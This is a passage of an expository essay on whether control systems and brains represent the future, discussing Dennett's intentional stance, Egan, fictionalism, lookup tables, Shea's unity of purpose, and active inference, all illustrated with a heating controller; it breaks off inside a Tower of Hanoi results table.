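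## The view that representations are tools for explaining behaviour

Philosophers who see representations as an interpreter's tools think that saying "she expects" is justified when it helps us predict what someone will do. A passenger who sees Benedetta turn towards the trains at Malpensa might say that she wants to see the cathedral and expects the train to take her into Milan. The passenger can then predict, without any theory of her brain, that she will buy a ticket and that she will look for a bus if the train is cancelled. By the same standard, "the heater foresees the cold" is justified if it helps us predict well what the heater will do, whatever its internal mechanism.

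### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known form of this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who first stated it in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. As a first rule, Dennett credits a system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it.

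In the stone house example, the stance lets an interpreter attribute foresight to the controller but not to the thermostat, without opening either device. The controller has received a bulletin forecasting −4 degrees, which bears on its purpose of keeping the room at 20, so it ought to expect a frost and start heating early. One desire and two beliefs about the present (the room is too cold, the boiler is off) are enough to predict everything the thermostat does, so adding an expectation about tonight would not improve the predictions.

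Dennett applies the stance widely. Where storms come late in spring, he advises planting apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He also repeats an electrician's remark that lightning wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. He admits that these examples mix serious attributions with metaphors and perhaps frauds, but he thinks sorting the systems that really have beliefs from those we only treat as if they did would be an endless task.

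The stance still needs some restriction to keep it from applying to everything. A lecturer could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and invented the beliefs to fit. Economists face a similar difficulty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to whole histories of action. The neighbour's claim that the timer can tell when a frost is coming is better than the lecturer's because it can be shown to be false, as it is on the first mild evening.

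### Patterns in the heater's log

If an attribution depends on how useful it is to a predictor, it may seem to depend on how clever the predictor is. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics alone and would find us as simple as thermostats. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. He imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every movement on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles off, and could not explain how the human predicted the arrival from so little information. Dennett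 holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is a matter of fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with an idea from information theory. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, and adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anybody ever thinks of it.

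The same approach works for the heater's log. Suppose an engineer has recorded whether the heater started early on each of 1,000 nights. A night-by-night copy takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that the person receiving the log already has the weather forecasts and that, with 30 exceptions, the heater started early on exactly the nights when frost was forecast. Picking out one night in 1,000 takes 10 bits, so listing the exceptions takes 300. That leaves 700 bits for stating the rule, enough for a sentence of about 85 characters in ordinary computer text. The log therefore contains a real pattern involving frost forecasts. The timer's log also has a pattern, since the heater starts every night, but mentioning frost would only make the description longer.

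Two patterns in the same data can both be real. One person may bet on the heater using the frost rule alone and accept a few losses, while another also works out when the exceptions come, and so loses less often but spends far longer calculating. Dennett says that both will get rich, and that there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. Similarly, more than one goal may fit the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player, whose goal could be described as winning the match, or as winning it within a certain margin or in less than a certain time.

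Dennett calls his position mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points but, unlike arbitrarily chosen ones, are useful in physics. Jerry Fodor, a stronger realist, held that the pattern in behaviour is real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures. Dennett thinks some matching structure is likely, but he treats this as a second empirical claim, which could be false even if the pattern in behaviour is real.

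### Content as a gloss or a fiction

Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University who wrote *Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that the core of a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, and how. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a mechanism takes in light intensities from across the retina and computes a smoothed second derivative of them. For Egan, saying that the mechanism detects edges adds an *intentional gloss*, which connects the mathematics to the theorist's original question of how people see objects. She holds that the inner structures are real and that the mathematics describes them, but that no special natural relation connects them to edges.

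In these terms the forecasting rule takes five numbers and returns

r − T − u + d₁ + d₂

where r is the target, T the temperature, u the last command, and d₁ and d₂ the two forecast gusts. An engineer could install the same circuit in a water tank, with r and T as levels, u as water already in the pipe, and d₁ and d₂ as the amounts that people are about to draw off. The circuit would then foresee showers instead of gusts, although nothing in it had changed. Dennett makes a similar point about the thermostat, whose control box could equally regulate a tank or the speed of a train. He adds that the freedom shrinks as a device gains more ways of sensing and acting. A thermostat that could see people shivering, buy its own fuel, and conclude that it was somewhere cold on learning that it was in Winnipeg in December would work in hardly any other setting.

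Egan's account makes Chrisley's puzzle about the predator less troubling. If content is a gloss, a theorist may describe the predator as "thirty seconds away" or "here in thirty seconds", whichever serves the explanation. Its weak point is that voltages are not numbers either, so a critic can ask what makes it true that the circuit computes this sum and not some other function.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the concept of representation does for scientists, rather than what representation is. He argues that it lets them use the structure of a mechanism's surroundings as a model of the mechanism. Investigators of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the heavens, describe one of its parts by an irregularity in the moon's motion, from which they can work out how the part must move. Scientists speak of "misrepresentation"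 when a mechanism departs from the model, and they can often leave those cases out. The choice of content is still not arbitrary. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, correlates both with where a mouse is and with the way it is about to turn. Richmond thinks the ordinary standards of science favour describing this activity as a record of the mouse's present location rather than an anticipation of the turn, because mice tend to move to one side before they turn, and that movement explains the second correlation.

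Fictionalists go further. They treat claims about inner representations like claims about Sherlock Holmes, which can be right or wrong within the story without being true of the world. Some philosophers read predictive processing in this way. The view is attractive because scientists can keep saying that a cell "expects" a signal without anyone having to find the natural relation that makes the cell's state about that signal. Mark Sprevak worked out a version of this position in 2013, but concluded that it does not really escape that problem and cannot account for the explanatory power of representational talk. The second difficulty seems more serious. If the controller's expectation of frost is only part of a story, we still have to explain why we can use the story to predict what the heater does, and the explanation will have to mention something in the controller that varies with the forecast.

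Suppose the householder asks whether her heater *really* foresaw the frost. Dennett can say that it did, if saying so reliably predicts the heater's behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact to find. Egan can say that the controller computed a function which, in this house, keeps the room warm through a frost, and that "foresaw" is a useful way of describing this. A fictionalist will say that strictly speaking it did not, but that the word is convenient enough to keep.

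### The lookup table

If the controller works in whole numbers, with temperatures from 10 to 30, targets from 15 to 25, commands from −10 to 10, and each of two forecast gusts from 0 to 9, there are 21 × 11 × 21 × 10 × 10 = 485,100 possible situations. An engineer could run the forecasting rule on every one, store the answers in a table and delete the rule. The table would then send the same heat at the same time as the rule would, so it would also pass the tests in which the gust moves or the target drops, however late the change.

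Critics object that the intentional stance treats the rule and the table alike, even though using the rule involves working out what is going to happen and using the table only involves looking up an answer. Ned Block made the best-known argument of this kind, about intelligence, by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation up to a certain length. If foresight means thinking ahead, an account that doesn't distinguish the rule from the table leaves foresight out.

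Interpretivists usually reply that the table and the rule give different results when tested on a wider range of cases. The table has no entry for a forecast gust of 12, but the rule handles it easily. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one contributor suggests requiring that an interpretation also predict behaviour in situations unlike those already seen. An interpretation that does this will probably have to mirror the actual causes of the behaviour. Interpretivists can also borrow an argument about size from supporters of inner representation. With ten forecast gusts instead of two, the table would need about 49 trillion entries. Dennett uses this sort of rapid growth to argue that the brain, which is finite, compact and quick, must rely on some economical principles of representation.

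If there is time for only 1,000 tests, the strength of the reply depends on how many of the table's entries are wrong. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, the chance that 1,000 situations drawn at random all miss the faults is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If one entry in ten thousand is wrong, the table passes about nine times in ten. Passing is therefore good evidence that the controller will do well in situations like those sampled, which is most of what someone predicting its behaviour wants to know. It isn't evidence about gusts of 12, or about whether the controller calculates anything. Any digital controller accepts only finitely many different inputs over a limited period, so some possible table would match it on all of them.

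The argument from size is better evidence of calculation, but it depends on knowing how much the box can store, which is a fact about the inside. Tests that interfere with the mechanism also depend on knowing about the inside. Doubling the weight that the rule gives to forecasts changes its answer to almost every forecast of a gust, while altering one entry in the table changes one answer. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests by intervention for a related purpose, to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that an agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than a goal, and that good behaviour may mask a different objective.

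Dennett therefore has to accept that a perfect table expects the gust as much as the rule does. He could reply that the engineer had to run the rule almost half a million times to fill the table, so the foresight was hers. That is plausible, but he would then be relying on the table's history instead of what the table does.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends the stance on narrower grounds. It argues that explaining behaviour by wants and thoughts is legitimate when this groups together behaviours that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected, such as the different things an animal does to get food. This seems right for animals, but applied to the two controllers it has the odd result that talk of goals and expectations adds more for the table than for the rule. The table's entries have nothing in common except that each suits the target and the forecast, so such talk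 connects entries that the mechanism leaves separate. The rule already connects its outputs through one line of arithmetic.

### Coherence and agency

An interpreter who uses the intentional stance starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downwards as the case requires. The goals and beliefs he ascribes must therefore be reasonably coherent, or they will predict nothing. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that believing in real inner representations does not guarantee such coherence, and that those who hold this view ought to require it. In discussing what makes an AI system an agent, he uses *outcome-directedness* for accounts based purely on behaviour, and *goal-directedness* for accounts that appeal to real inner representations of goals and to how the system calculates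 with them.

Suppose the stone house gets a new controller with two parts, one to keep the room warm and one to keep the air fresh by opening a window. An hour with the window open clears the air but cools the room by four degrees. An hour with the window shut and the heater on warms the room by four degrees but makes the air as stale as it was before the window opened. Each part correctly predicts what will happen to its own goal if it does nothing, and acts in time. The two parts take control in alternate hours. After eight hours, the room is as cold and stale as it was at the start, and the heater has used four hours' worth of fuel.

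It is hard to tell from the controller's overall behaviour what its goal is. It does not act like a system that wants a warm room, fresh air or a sensible compromise between them, so a behaviour-based account gives it little claim to be an agent. But an engineer who looked inside would find two goals, two forward models and a night of accurate forecasts. If agency consisted in having such representations and using them to choose actions, the controller would easily qualify. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe the contrast as one of method. They write that realists tend to ascribe representations piecemeal, so that whether a system has one is largely independent of whether it has another, and that Shea suggests realists should learn from instrumentalists and ascribe them to agents *en bloc*.

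The controller lacks a way of trading warmth against fresh air that stays fairly stable from one hour to the next. With one, it might open the window for ten minutes before heating, or let the room stay at 18 degrees. Shea gives the human example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends, and has to weigh the two in a relatively consistent way. He does not require perfect consistency, since substantial incoherence is normal in people. On his account, agency comes in degrees, and mechanisms for coherence are one dimension of it, alongside how sophisticated a system is at representing goals and working out how to reach them. The need for such mechanisms grows as planning becomes more elaborate, because the system can then do more things that undo its own work.

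The example also shows that whether we attribute foresight to a system depends on where we draw its boundary. The warmth part and the air part are each easy to predict from the intentional stance, and there is as much reason to attribute foresight to each of them as to the original controller. Foresight about particular goals can therefore exist without a single agent to pursue them. A realist can easily accept this, and an interpretivist can too, but has to apply the stance twice, once to each part.

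### What the attribution licenses

On the interpretivist view, someone who rightly says that a controller foresees frost can use that description to predict how it will respond when the bulletin or the target changes. If its behaviour also shows unity of purpose, there is a case for calling it an agent. Some researchers want more than behavioural evidence, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent partly by its internal architecture. Others accept behaviour as sufficient, as in a test by Chiappetta and Mahari described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The test, derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent, scores an AI system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The resulting levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk. Predicting behaviour is enough for much of risk management, since a system that reliably plans around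 obstacles needs watching whatever its plans consist of.

Using representations to explain a system's behaviour does not show that the system feels anything, or that events can go well or badly for it. In Dennett's example, we predict that a chess computer will not take a knight by saying that it "knows" it would then lose a rook and does not want to. This prediction works equally well whether or not losing a rook could matter to the computer. Arguing that a controller dreads the cold, or that a warm room is good for it, would require evidence other than its success in starting the heater on time.

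## What predictive processing says about foresight

Predictive processing is a family of theories according to which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Despite the name, most of these predictions concern input that is arriving at that moment. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have extended the approach to action and planning in a theory called *active inference*. This theory treats both an organism's beliefs about what will happen and its goals as expectations, so it is easy to confuse a model of the future with a model of the organism's goals.

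### Predicting input that is arriving now

The starting point is a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensory input. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, trace Friston's work back to simple models of this kind in statistics. With s for the hidden cause and o for the observation, the model is

P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

P(s), the *prior*, is the probability of the cause before the observation, and P(o | s), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the observation given that cause.

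Suppose a controller has a thermometer but cannot sense whether the window is open. Its model gives an open window a prior probability of 0.1. An open window produces a low reading with probability 0.8, and a shut one with probability 0.2. When the thermometer reads low, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the window is open to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

With many possible causes, the sum in the denominator becomes too long to calculate. Active inference avoids the sum by adjusting an approximate belief, Q(s), to reduce a quantity called *variational free energy*:

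F = D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ] − ln P(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The last term, −ln P(o), is the *surprise* of the observation, which is high when the observation is improbable under the model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If the controller gets a low reading and keeps its old belief of 0.1, the free energy is 1.47 nats. Revising the belief to 0.31 lowers it to 1.35, the surprise of a low reading, and no further change of belief can lower it. But if the controller shuts the window and the reading returns to normal, the surprise falls to 0.30. Perception can reduce only the divergence, whereas action can also reduce the surprise. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) build much of their argument in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* on this difference.

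*Predictive coding* is a proposal about how the brain might carry out such revisions. Higher levels of a hierarchy send predictions down, lower levels send errors up, and the predictions change until the errors are small.

So far, the controller has only inferred the cause of a reading it already had. Its model contains no information about what the window or the weather will do next. According to Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, variational free energy depends only on past and present observations. A brain could therefore predict all its current input accurately and still be unprepared for a coming frost.

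### Preferences written as expectations

An animal that lay in the midday sun and accurately predicted sunburn and dehydration would have little prediction error, but it would soon die. Pezzulo and colleagues propose that a successful animal instead predicts a body temperature of about 37 degrees. When its temperature rises above that, it removes the error by moving into the shade. They compare such priors to set points. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, similarly describe the generative model in terms of "expectations about how the world should be".

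In a simulation by Pezzulo and colleagues, a finger starts vertical, but the system has a prior that it is horizontal. This prior pulls the system's estimate of the angle away from vertical. The estimate then differs from the sensed angle, and a reflex reduces this error by moving the finger. After about 100 steps, both the finger and the estimate are horizontal.

The same approach gives a familiar result in the room with the late heater. Let the controller expect 20 degrees, with a normal distribution whose variance is 1. The surprise of a reading T is then

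(T − 20)² / 2 + a constant

and its slope is T − 20. To reduce the surprise, the controller should push the temperature in the opposite direction, by sending heat of 20 − T. This is exactly the reactive rule, which acted too late to stop the gust from cooling the room. Describing the set point as a prediction did not give the controller any information about the gust. A model of how the world should be is no closer to foresight when someone writes it as a probability distribution.

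### Expected free energy

To plan, a system needs to evaluate observations it has not yet made. Active inference does this with *expected free energy*, which scores each available action by the outcomes it is likely to have. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give a form of it with two terms:

G(u) = D[ Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c) ] − E[ ln Q(o | s, u) ]

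Here Q(o | u) is the forecast of what the system will observe if it takes action u, and P(o | c) describes which observations it prefers. The divergence between them is the *risk*. The second term, including its minus sign, is the *ambiguity*, the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the system knew the hidden state. A fuller version also rewards actions that would improve the model. The system favours actions with low expected free energy.

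Suppose the stone house's controller prefers warm to cold at dawn, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it starts the heater now, it forecasts warm with probability 0.8 and cold with probability 0.2. If it waits, it forecasts 0.3 and 0.7. The risks are

start now: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04 nats

wait: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03 nats

If the ambiguity is the same for both, starting now is better. The theory uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities, which here gives starting now a probability of about 0.73.

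The forecast and the preference affect the result separately. Suppose the householder goes away and wants the room cold for storing apples, so the preference becomes 0.1 for warm and 0.9 for cold. The forecasts stay the same, but the risk of starting now rises to 1.36 nats and the risk of waiting falls to 0.15. The forecasting rule passed the same test when its target dropped to 18 degrees. A controller that actually performs this calculation uses its forecast as a guiding representation of the coming dawn.

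Writing a preference as a probability has an odd consequence, as a third option shows. Suppose a larger heater would make the room warm for certain. Its risk is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, which is more than the 0.04 for the heater that fails one night in five. With a preference of 0.9 for warmth, the risk term is lowest when the room is cold at dawn one night in ten, not when warmth is as likely as possible.

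Whether the ambiguity term corrects this depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the smaller heater always warms the room but the thermometer misreads it as cold one time in five, ambiguity adds 0.50 nats to the smaller heater's score, and the controller chooses the larger one. If the thermometer is perfect and the uncertainty is about how the night will turn out, ambiguity adds nothing and the controller chooses the smaller heater. It then risks a cold room partly because it will learn from the outcome. A designer who only wants a warm room can avoid this by setting the preference much closer to 1.

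### A forecast, a goal or both

In the planning calculation, the preference is a goal, although it is written as a probability. Suppose the heater has broken, so that every action leads to a cold room with probability 0.7. The preference still gives cold a probability of 0.1. The controller would have strong reason to revise that number if it were a forecast. Because it is a goal, the controller can keep it and look for a way to satisfy it, such as calling an electrician.

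The finger simulation is harder to classify because its prior always serves as evidence about the finger's position and also serves as a goal when the finger can move. When Pezzulo and colleagues blocked the finger's movement, the estimate of its angle settled halfway between the true angle and the preferred one. By the same calculation, a controller with a preference for 20 degrees, a reading of 17 and no working heater would estimate that the room was at 18.5, whereas turning up the dial on an ordinary thermostat does not make the thermometer read higher.

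As in a Kalman filter, the size of the distortion depends on how uncertain each source is. Active inference describes this uncertainty in terms of *precision*, the inverse of variance, and the halfway result occurs when the prior and the senses have equal precision. Pezzulo and colleagues call the effect an optimism bias and compare it to misrepresentation. A very precise prior would make the system act more forcefully, but it would also make the system more wrong about where its finger was if it could not act.

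Millikan's account of intentions suggests why one state might still play both roles successfully. Intentions usually represent the future correctly, because people usually carry them out. Similarly, an expectation of 37 degrees accurately describes a healthy body most of the time, because the body acts to make it true. In a fever, the expectation is wrong as a description but still needed as a goal. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that someone at 39.8 degrees who merely came to expect that temperature would not survive for long.

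They conclude that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, which has decided in advance that it will stay alive and arranges the evidence to support that conclusion. Someone falling down the stairs may have every reason to predict a broken neck, but needs to treat the fall as highly unlikely and get back on their feet. This describes well how the preference for staying alive should affect action, but it would be a poor way to forecast, because the person has to know which way they are falling to put out the correct hand.

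### Whether the generative model is a representation

Gładziejewski argues that predictive coding posits real representations, because its generative models work like maps and meet the four conditions that he and Miłkowski set for structural representations. This claim is about guiding representations, and it offers an answer to Ramsey's job description challenge. Jakob Hohwy goes further and describes the mind as secluded from the world, with access only to its own predictions and prediction errors. On this view, perceiving a frosty window means inferring what would best explain the input.

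Hohwy treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same error. The brain perceives by changing a hypothesis to fit the data, and it acts to make the data fit the hypothesis. Bruineberg and colleagues reject this division between directions of fit. They see perception as preparation for action. For example, a person who is too hot finds a cold shower inviting and goes to it without first forming a goal. On their account, the generative model is the way an organism's body, skills and habits fit the places where it lives, rather than a description of those places in the head.

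Bruineberg and colleagues mainly argue that an accurate description is worthless unless it helps an organism to act. In an example of Hohwy's, someone sinks towards the seabed with a weight tied to their feet and perceives perfectly well what is happening. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the possibility of cutting the rope with the knife in their pocket should now drive the person. This shows why perception has to serve action, but it does not remove the need for representation. The knife is out of sight and the rope is still whole, so something has to connect the knife to a cut rope before the person can see either.

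The view that models are inner representations can also accommodate much of the criticism. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* argues for representations whose contents are relative to the organism and which help it act successfully rather than copy the world faithfully. Maps in the hippocampus seem to fit this description. Pezzulo and colleagues report that more hippocampal cells respond to places near goals than to places elsewhere, so the map is more detailed where detail is useful.

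Ramstead and colleagues think both sides have overlooked a distinction between two probability distributions, the *recognition density* and the generative model. The recognition density is the approximate belief Q(s), the organism's best guess about what is causing its input. The organism's internal states encode it, and they accept that these states may have much in common with structural representations. The generative model "does *not* encode anything". An organism's behaviour entails the model, in the sense that its states and actions conform to the relations the model specifies. Ramstead and colleagues therefore treat the model as a system of control that uses representation-like states but is not itself a representation.

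In the window example, this means that something in the controller encodes the belief that the window is open with probability 0.31, but nothing needs to encode the equation P(o, s). The distinction is useful for perception, because a circuit can revise its guesses correctly without storing the rule for revising them. It fits planning less well, because to calculate a 0.2 chance of a cold dawn, a controller has to use information about how heaters warm houses, which it must contain in some form. Pezzulo and colleagues, who also include Friston, suggest that the brain might encode the model's parameters in the connections between neurons and its current beliefs in the neurons' activity.

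A fictionalist can accept all the mathematics and deny that either distribution represents anything. On one such reading, we can describe the theory's prediction signals, error signals, priors, likelihoods and posteriors without saying that they represent anything. Scientists still cannot do without talk of what the brain represents, but on this reading its only use is explanatory.

*Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the dispute is over the content of generative models, and that the theory does not constrain that content enough to settle it. In *Predicting Peace*, Clark also thinks it is "not clear-cut" whether inner states keep the contents philosophers used to give them. This seems right about content in general. A person can know every probability in the window model and still wonder whether the state labelled "open" is about the window, the draught or the need to close something.

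### Whose model it is

Some versions of the theory apply generative models far beyond brains. They start from a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that statistically separates a system from its surroundings, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. In the stone house, the controller's thermometer and switch would be part of its blanket. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* holds that anything that exists because it has such a blanket can be described as having an implicit generative model.

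*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* argues that the mathematics describes a scientist's model of the organism, not a model the organism has. The reactive rule shows why this is a serious worry. An engineer can derive the rule from an expectation of 20 degrees with a variance of 1. She can also use a variance of 4, which makes the slope of the surprise a quarter as steep, and have the controller respond to that slope four times as strongly. The controller sends the same heat in both cases. She can't tell from the circuit which variance belongs to it, so she has no reason to think it contains either distribution.

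Some defenders make only a modest claim. *Representation Wars* (Constant, Clark and Friston, 2021) says that any system with states it tends to return to will look "as if" it is trying to minimise free energy, and compares the process to a river flowing downhill. Critics need not object to this, since it treats the model as a tool for explaining the system. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* adds that generative models differ, and emphasises those that cover the consequences of action. This is a better reply about foresight, because a stone and a planner would have different kinds of model even if both had one.

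Defenders can also appeal to earlier work, cited by Friston and colleagues, in which the theory quantitatively predicted changes in the activity and connections of cultured neurons. Successful predictions support the theory as an explanation, but they don't show that an organism uses a model, since equations can predict a planet's path without the planet using them. To show that an organism plans with a model, a researcher would need to change the part thought to represent an action's consequences and see whether the organism's choices change to match. This is easy in a simulated animal, because the programmer knows where the model is.

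### Models for acting and models for planning

Pezzulo and colleagues describe two simulated rodents that use their models for very different purposes. One finds how far away an object is by sweeping its whiskers. Its model predicts a touch at the end of each forward sweep. If no touch comes, the next sweep is wider, and if the touch comes too early, the next is narrower. Once the errors are small, an experimenter can work out the object's distance from the width of the sweep. But the model only relates whisker movements to touches, and has no variable for distance or for objects. The width of the sweep guides the animal's whiskers, but perhaps only the experimenter treats it as a measure of distance.

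The other simulated rodent runs in a W-shaped maze, where it gets a reward for visiting the corridors in the order centre, left, centre, right. It has one map of the maze and another of the task. The task map has two states for the centre corridor, one for after a visit to the left corridor and one for after a visit to the right. The rodent observes the same things in the centre corridor in both cases, so it must remember where it has been. The task map selects the next corridor and passes it down as a prior, and the maze map plans a route by comparing the expected free energy of different sequences of actions.

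When the programmers interrupted the messages between the two maps, the rodent had trouble choosing where to go from the centre because it could no longer tell the two centre states apart. Pezzulo and colleagues say that this agrees with experiments that disrupted activity in the hippocampus. In the simulation, the result is good evidence of guiding representations, since the damage caused exactly the mistake one would expect from the maps' content. The agreement with living animals supports the model as an explanation but does not show that their brains contain these two maps.

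Models for planning can also run when no input is arriving. In another simulation, the system learned several mazes better by generating imaginary routes between periods of exploration, including new combinations of routes it had taken. Pezzulo and colleagues emphasise that beliefs about the future cannot come directly from current observations, so a system has to generate the observations it would make. Grush's emulator was meant to explain this kind of offline use, which the whisker model lacks.

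Constant and colleagues use a similar contrast to try to reconcile supporters and opponents of representation. They count a process as representational if it is about something else and has satisfaction conditions with respect to that thing. Planning qualifies because the brain works out which hidden states each course of action would lead to and what it would then observe. But they add a second pathway, in which an observation leads straight to an action without any beliefs about hidden states or consequences. They call this *deontic action* because it usually comes from a shared social norm, such as stopping at a red light even when nobody else is on the road.

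Their example of a day at the beach shows how one pathway can replace the other. A child runs towards the sea, and her parent, unsure whether she is in danger, works out what might happen and runs after her. After many visits, stepping onto the sand is enough to make the parent reach for the child. The parent now reaches before any danger arises, so the behaviour is anticipatory even though it involves no planning. If the sea were a mile out, a parent who planned could let the child run, but the habit would still make the parent reach for her.

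On this proposal, foresight that adjusts to new prospects is representational. The other pathway resembles the wired controller that heats the room at every draught. Whether that pathway is free of representation depends on the criteria, because Millikan could call the link between sand and arm a pushmi-pullyu representation. Either way, the red light is a communicative representation. Other people put it there so that drivers would not have to work out who might be coming, and Constant and colleagues say it has come to represent what others typically do at a junction.

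Hohwy objects that an agent must first work out whether a habit suits the situation, and that this already requires a rich inner model. Constant and colleagues reply with the example of a good table-tennis player. Small, expected errors arise throughout a rally, and the player's habits handle them. Larger errors pass up the hierarchy only when something unexpected happens. These errors engage slower processes that draw on more knowledge, so no supervisor has to decide in advance when to switch.

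That works well for table tennis, where a mistake shows up within a fraction of a second, but less well for a frost due in four hours. At ten in the evening the room is at 20 degrees and there may be no unusual error for the habits to pass on. By the time one appears, it will be too late to warm the walls. An unexpected weather forecast could provide an error in time, but that error wouldn't be about the room's current state, so the system would need some model connecting tonight's weather to the walls.

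### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues divide behaviour into three kinds. *Reactive* behaviour reaches set points or follows reflexes without anticipating the sensory consequences. *Sentient* behaviour relies on a model of those consequences. *Intentional* behaviour also aims at a particular future state, which may be many steps away. They suggest that thermostats are merely reactive, that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be intentional. "Sentient" is a technical term here, and they leave open whether sentient systems have subjective experience.

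Their use of "reactive" is wider than the engineer's. It includes KL control, a method that selects the action whose anticipated states are closest to the preferred ones, when there is no uncertainty about the current state. The forecasting rule also compares an anticipated temperature with a target, and there is no uncertainty about the current temperature. It might therefore count as reactive in this scheme even though it starts heating before the gust. The scheme is partly about how a system deals with uncertainty, which is separate from whether it acts on a forecast.

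The three-part scheme grew out of a 2022 experiment in which neurons growing in a dish controlled the paddle in a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. Nobody knew what would work as a reward for them, so the experiment didn't use one. When the neurons missed the ball, they received either unpredictable noise or no stimulation. After a few minutes, they produced short rallies.

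Friston and colleagues simulated the experiment with an agent that saw a five-by-six grid of 30 pixels. The agent started with precise beliefs about how one hidden state followed another, but did not know what any state looked like or that it controlled the paddle. Whenever it missed, it received random input on every pixel. It gradually learned that some states led to unpredictable input, and avoided them because they were ambiguous. If each pixel was equally likely to be on or off after a miss, the ambiguity would be 30 ln 2, or about 21 nats, far more than any of the risks in the heater example.

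The simulated agent missed the ball until step 150, but within 512 steps, or about two minutes of game time, it had produced rallies of up to seven hits. When the box was eight units wide and four high, its rallies never exceeded four hits. The ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner in that box, so the paddle often had to move before a miss was close. The agent used its model to avoid confusing input, and could do so only when that input was imminent. It did not have the goal of hitting the ball, though an observer could predict its play by assuming that it did.

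To let the agent plan further ahead, they added what they call *inductive planning*. The agent receives an intended state and works backwards to find which states could lead there. Suppose a heater and a cooler can change a room's temperature by at most two degrees per step, and the intended temperature is 20. One step earlier, the room could be anywhere from 18 to 22, two steps earlier from 16 to 24, and three steps earlier from 14 to 26. A room at 15 degrees is therefore three steps away. Its next temperature must be between 16 and 24, so the controller rules out any action that would leave it below 16.

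In the full method, an action that leads to one of these ruled-out states receives a large penalty, H, and the agent chooses among actions according to G + H instead of G alone. This takes little computation because the backward search only determines which states can be reached from which others. It treats all transitions above a small probability threshold alike.

When the intended states were those in which the paddle hit the ball, the agent mastered the wider box, with rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and fluent play by about three minutes. Friston and colleagues never saw the living cultures do this, and suggest that the cultures' behaviour was sentient but not intentional. This difference is weak evidence about how the cultures work, because short rallies are compatible with many mechanisms and the simulated agent began with a precise model of transitions that nobody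 has shown the neurons to have. The model guides the paddle in the simulation, but so far it has only been used to explain the cultures' behaviour.

Another agent explored a maze for 256 steps and learned which squares were white and which were black. It preferred white squares, and was then given a distant square as its intended state. With a weak preference for white, it took a short cut across one black square, but with a strong preference it found a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares. The intended state therefore set the agent's destination, while the preference limited which routes it would take.

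The clearest comparison used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves pieces between towers to reach a target arrangement. This version had four coloured balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem, and both evaluated expected free energy only one step ahead.

| | Preferred outcomes only | With an intended state |
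|---|---|---|
| Problems of up to four moves | Could solve them | Solved all |
| Problems of five moves or more | Failed | Solved all |

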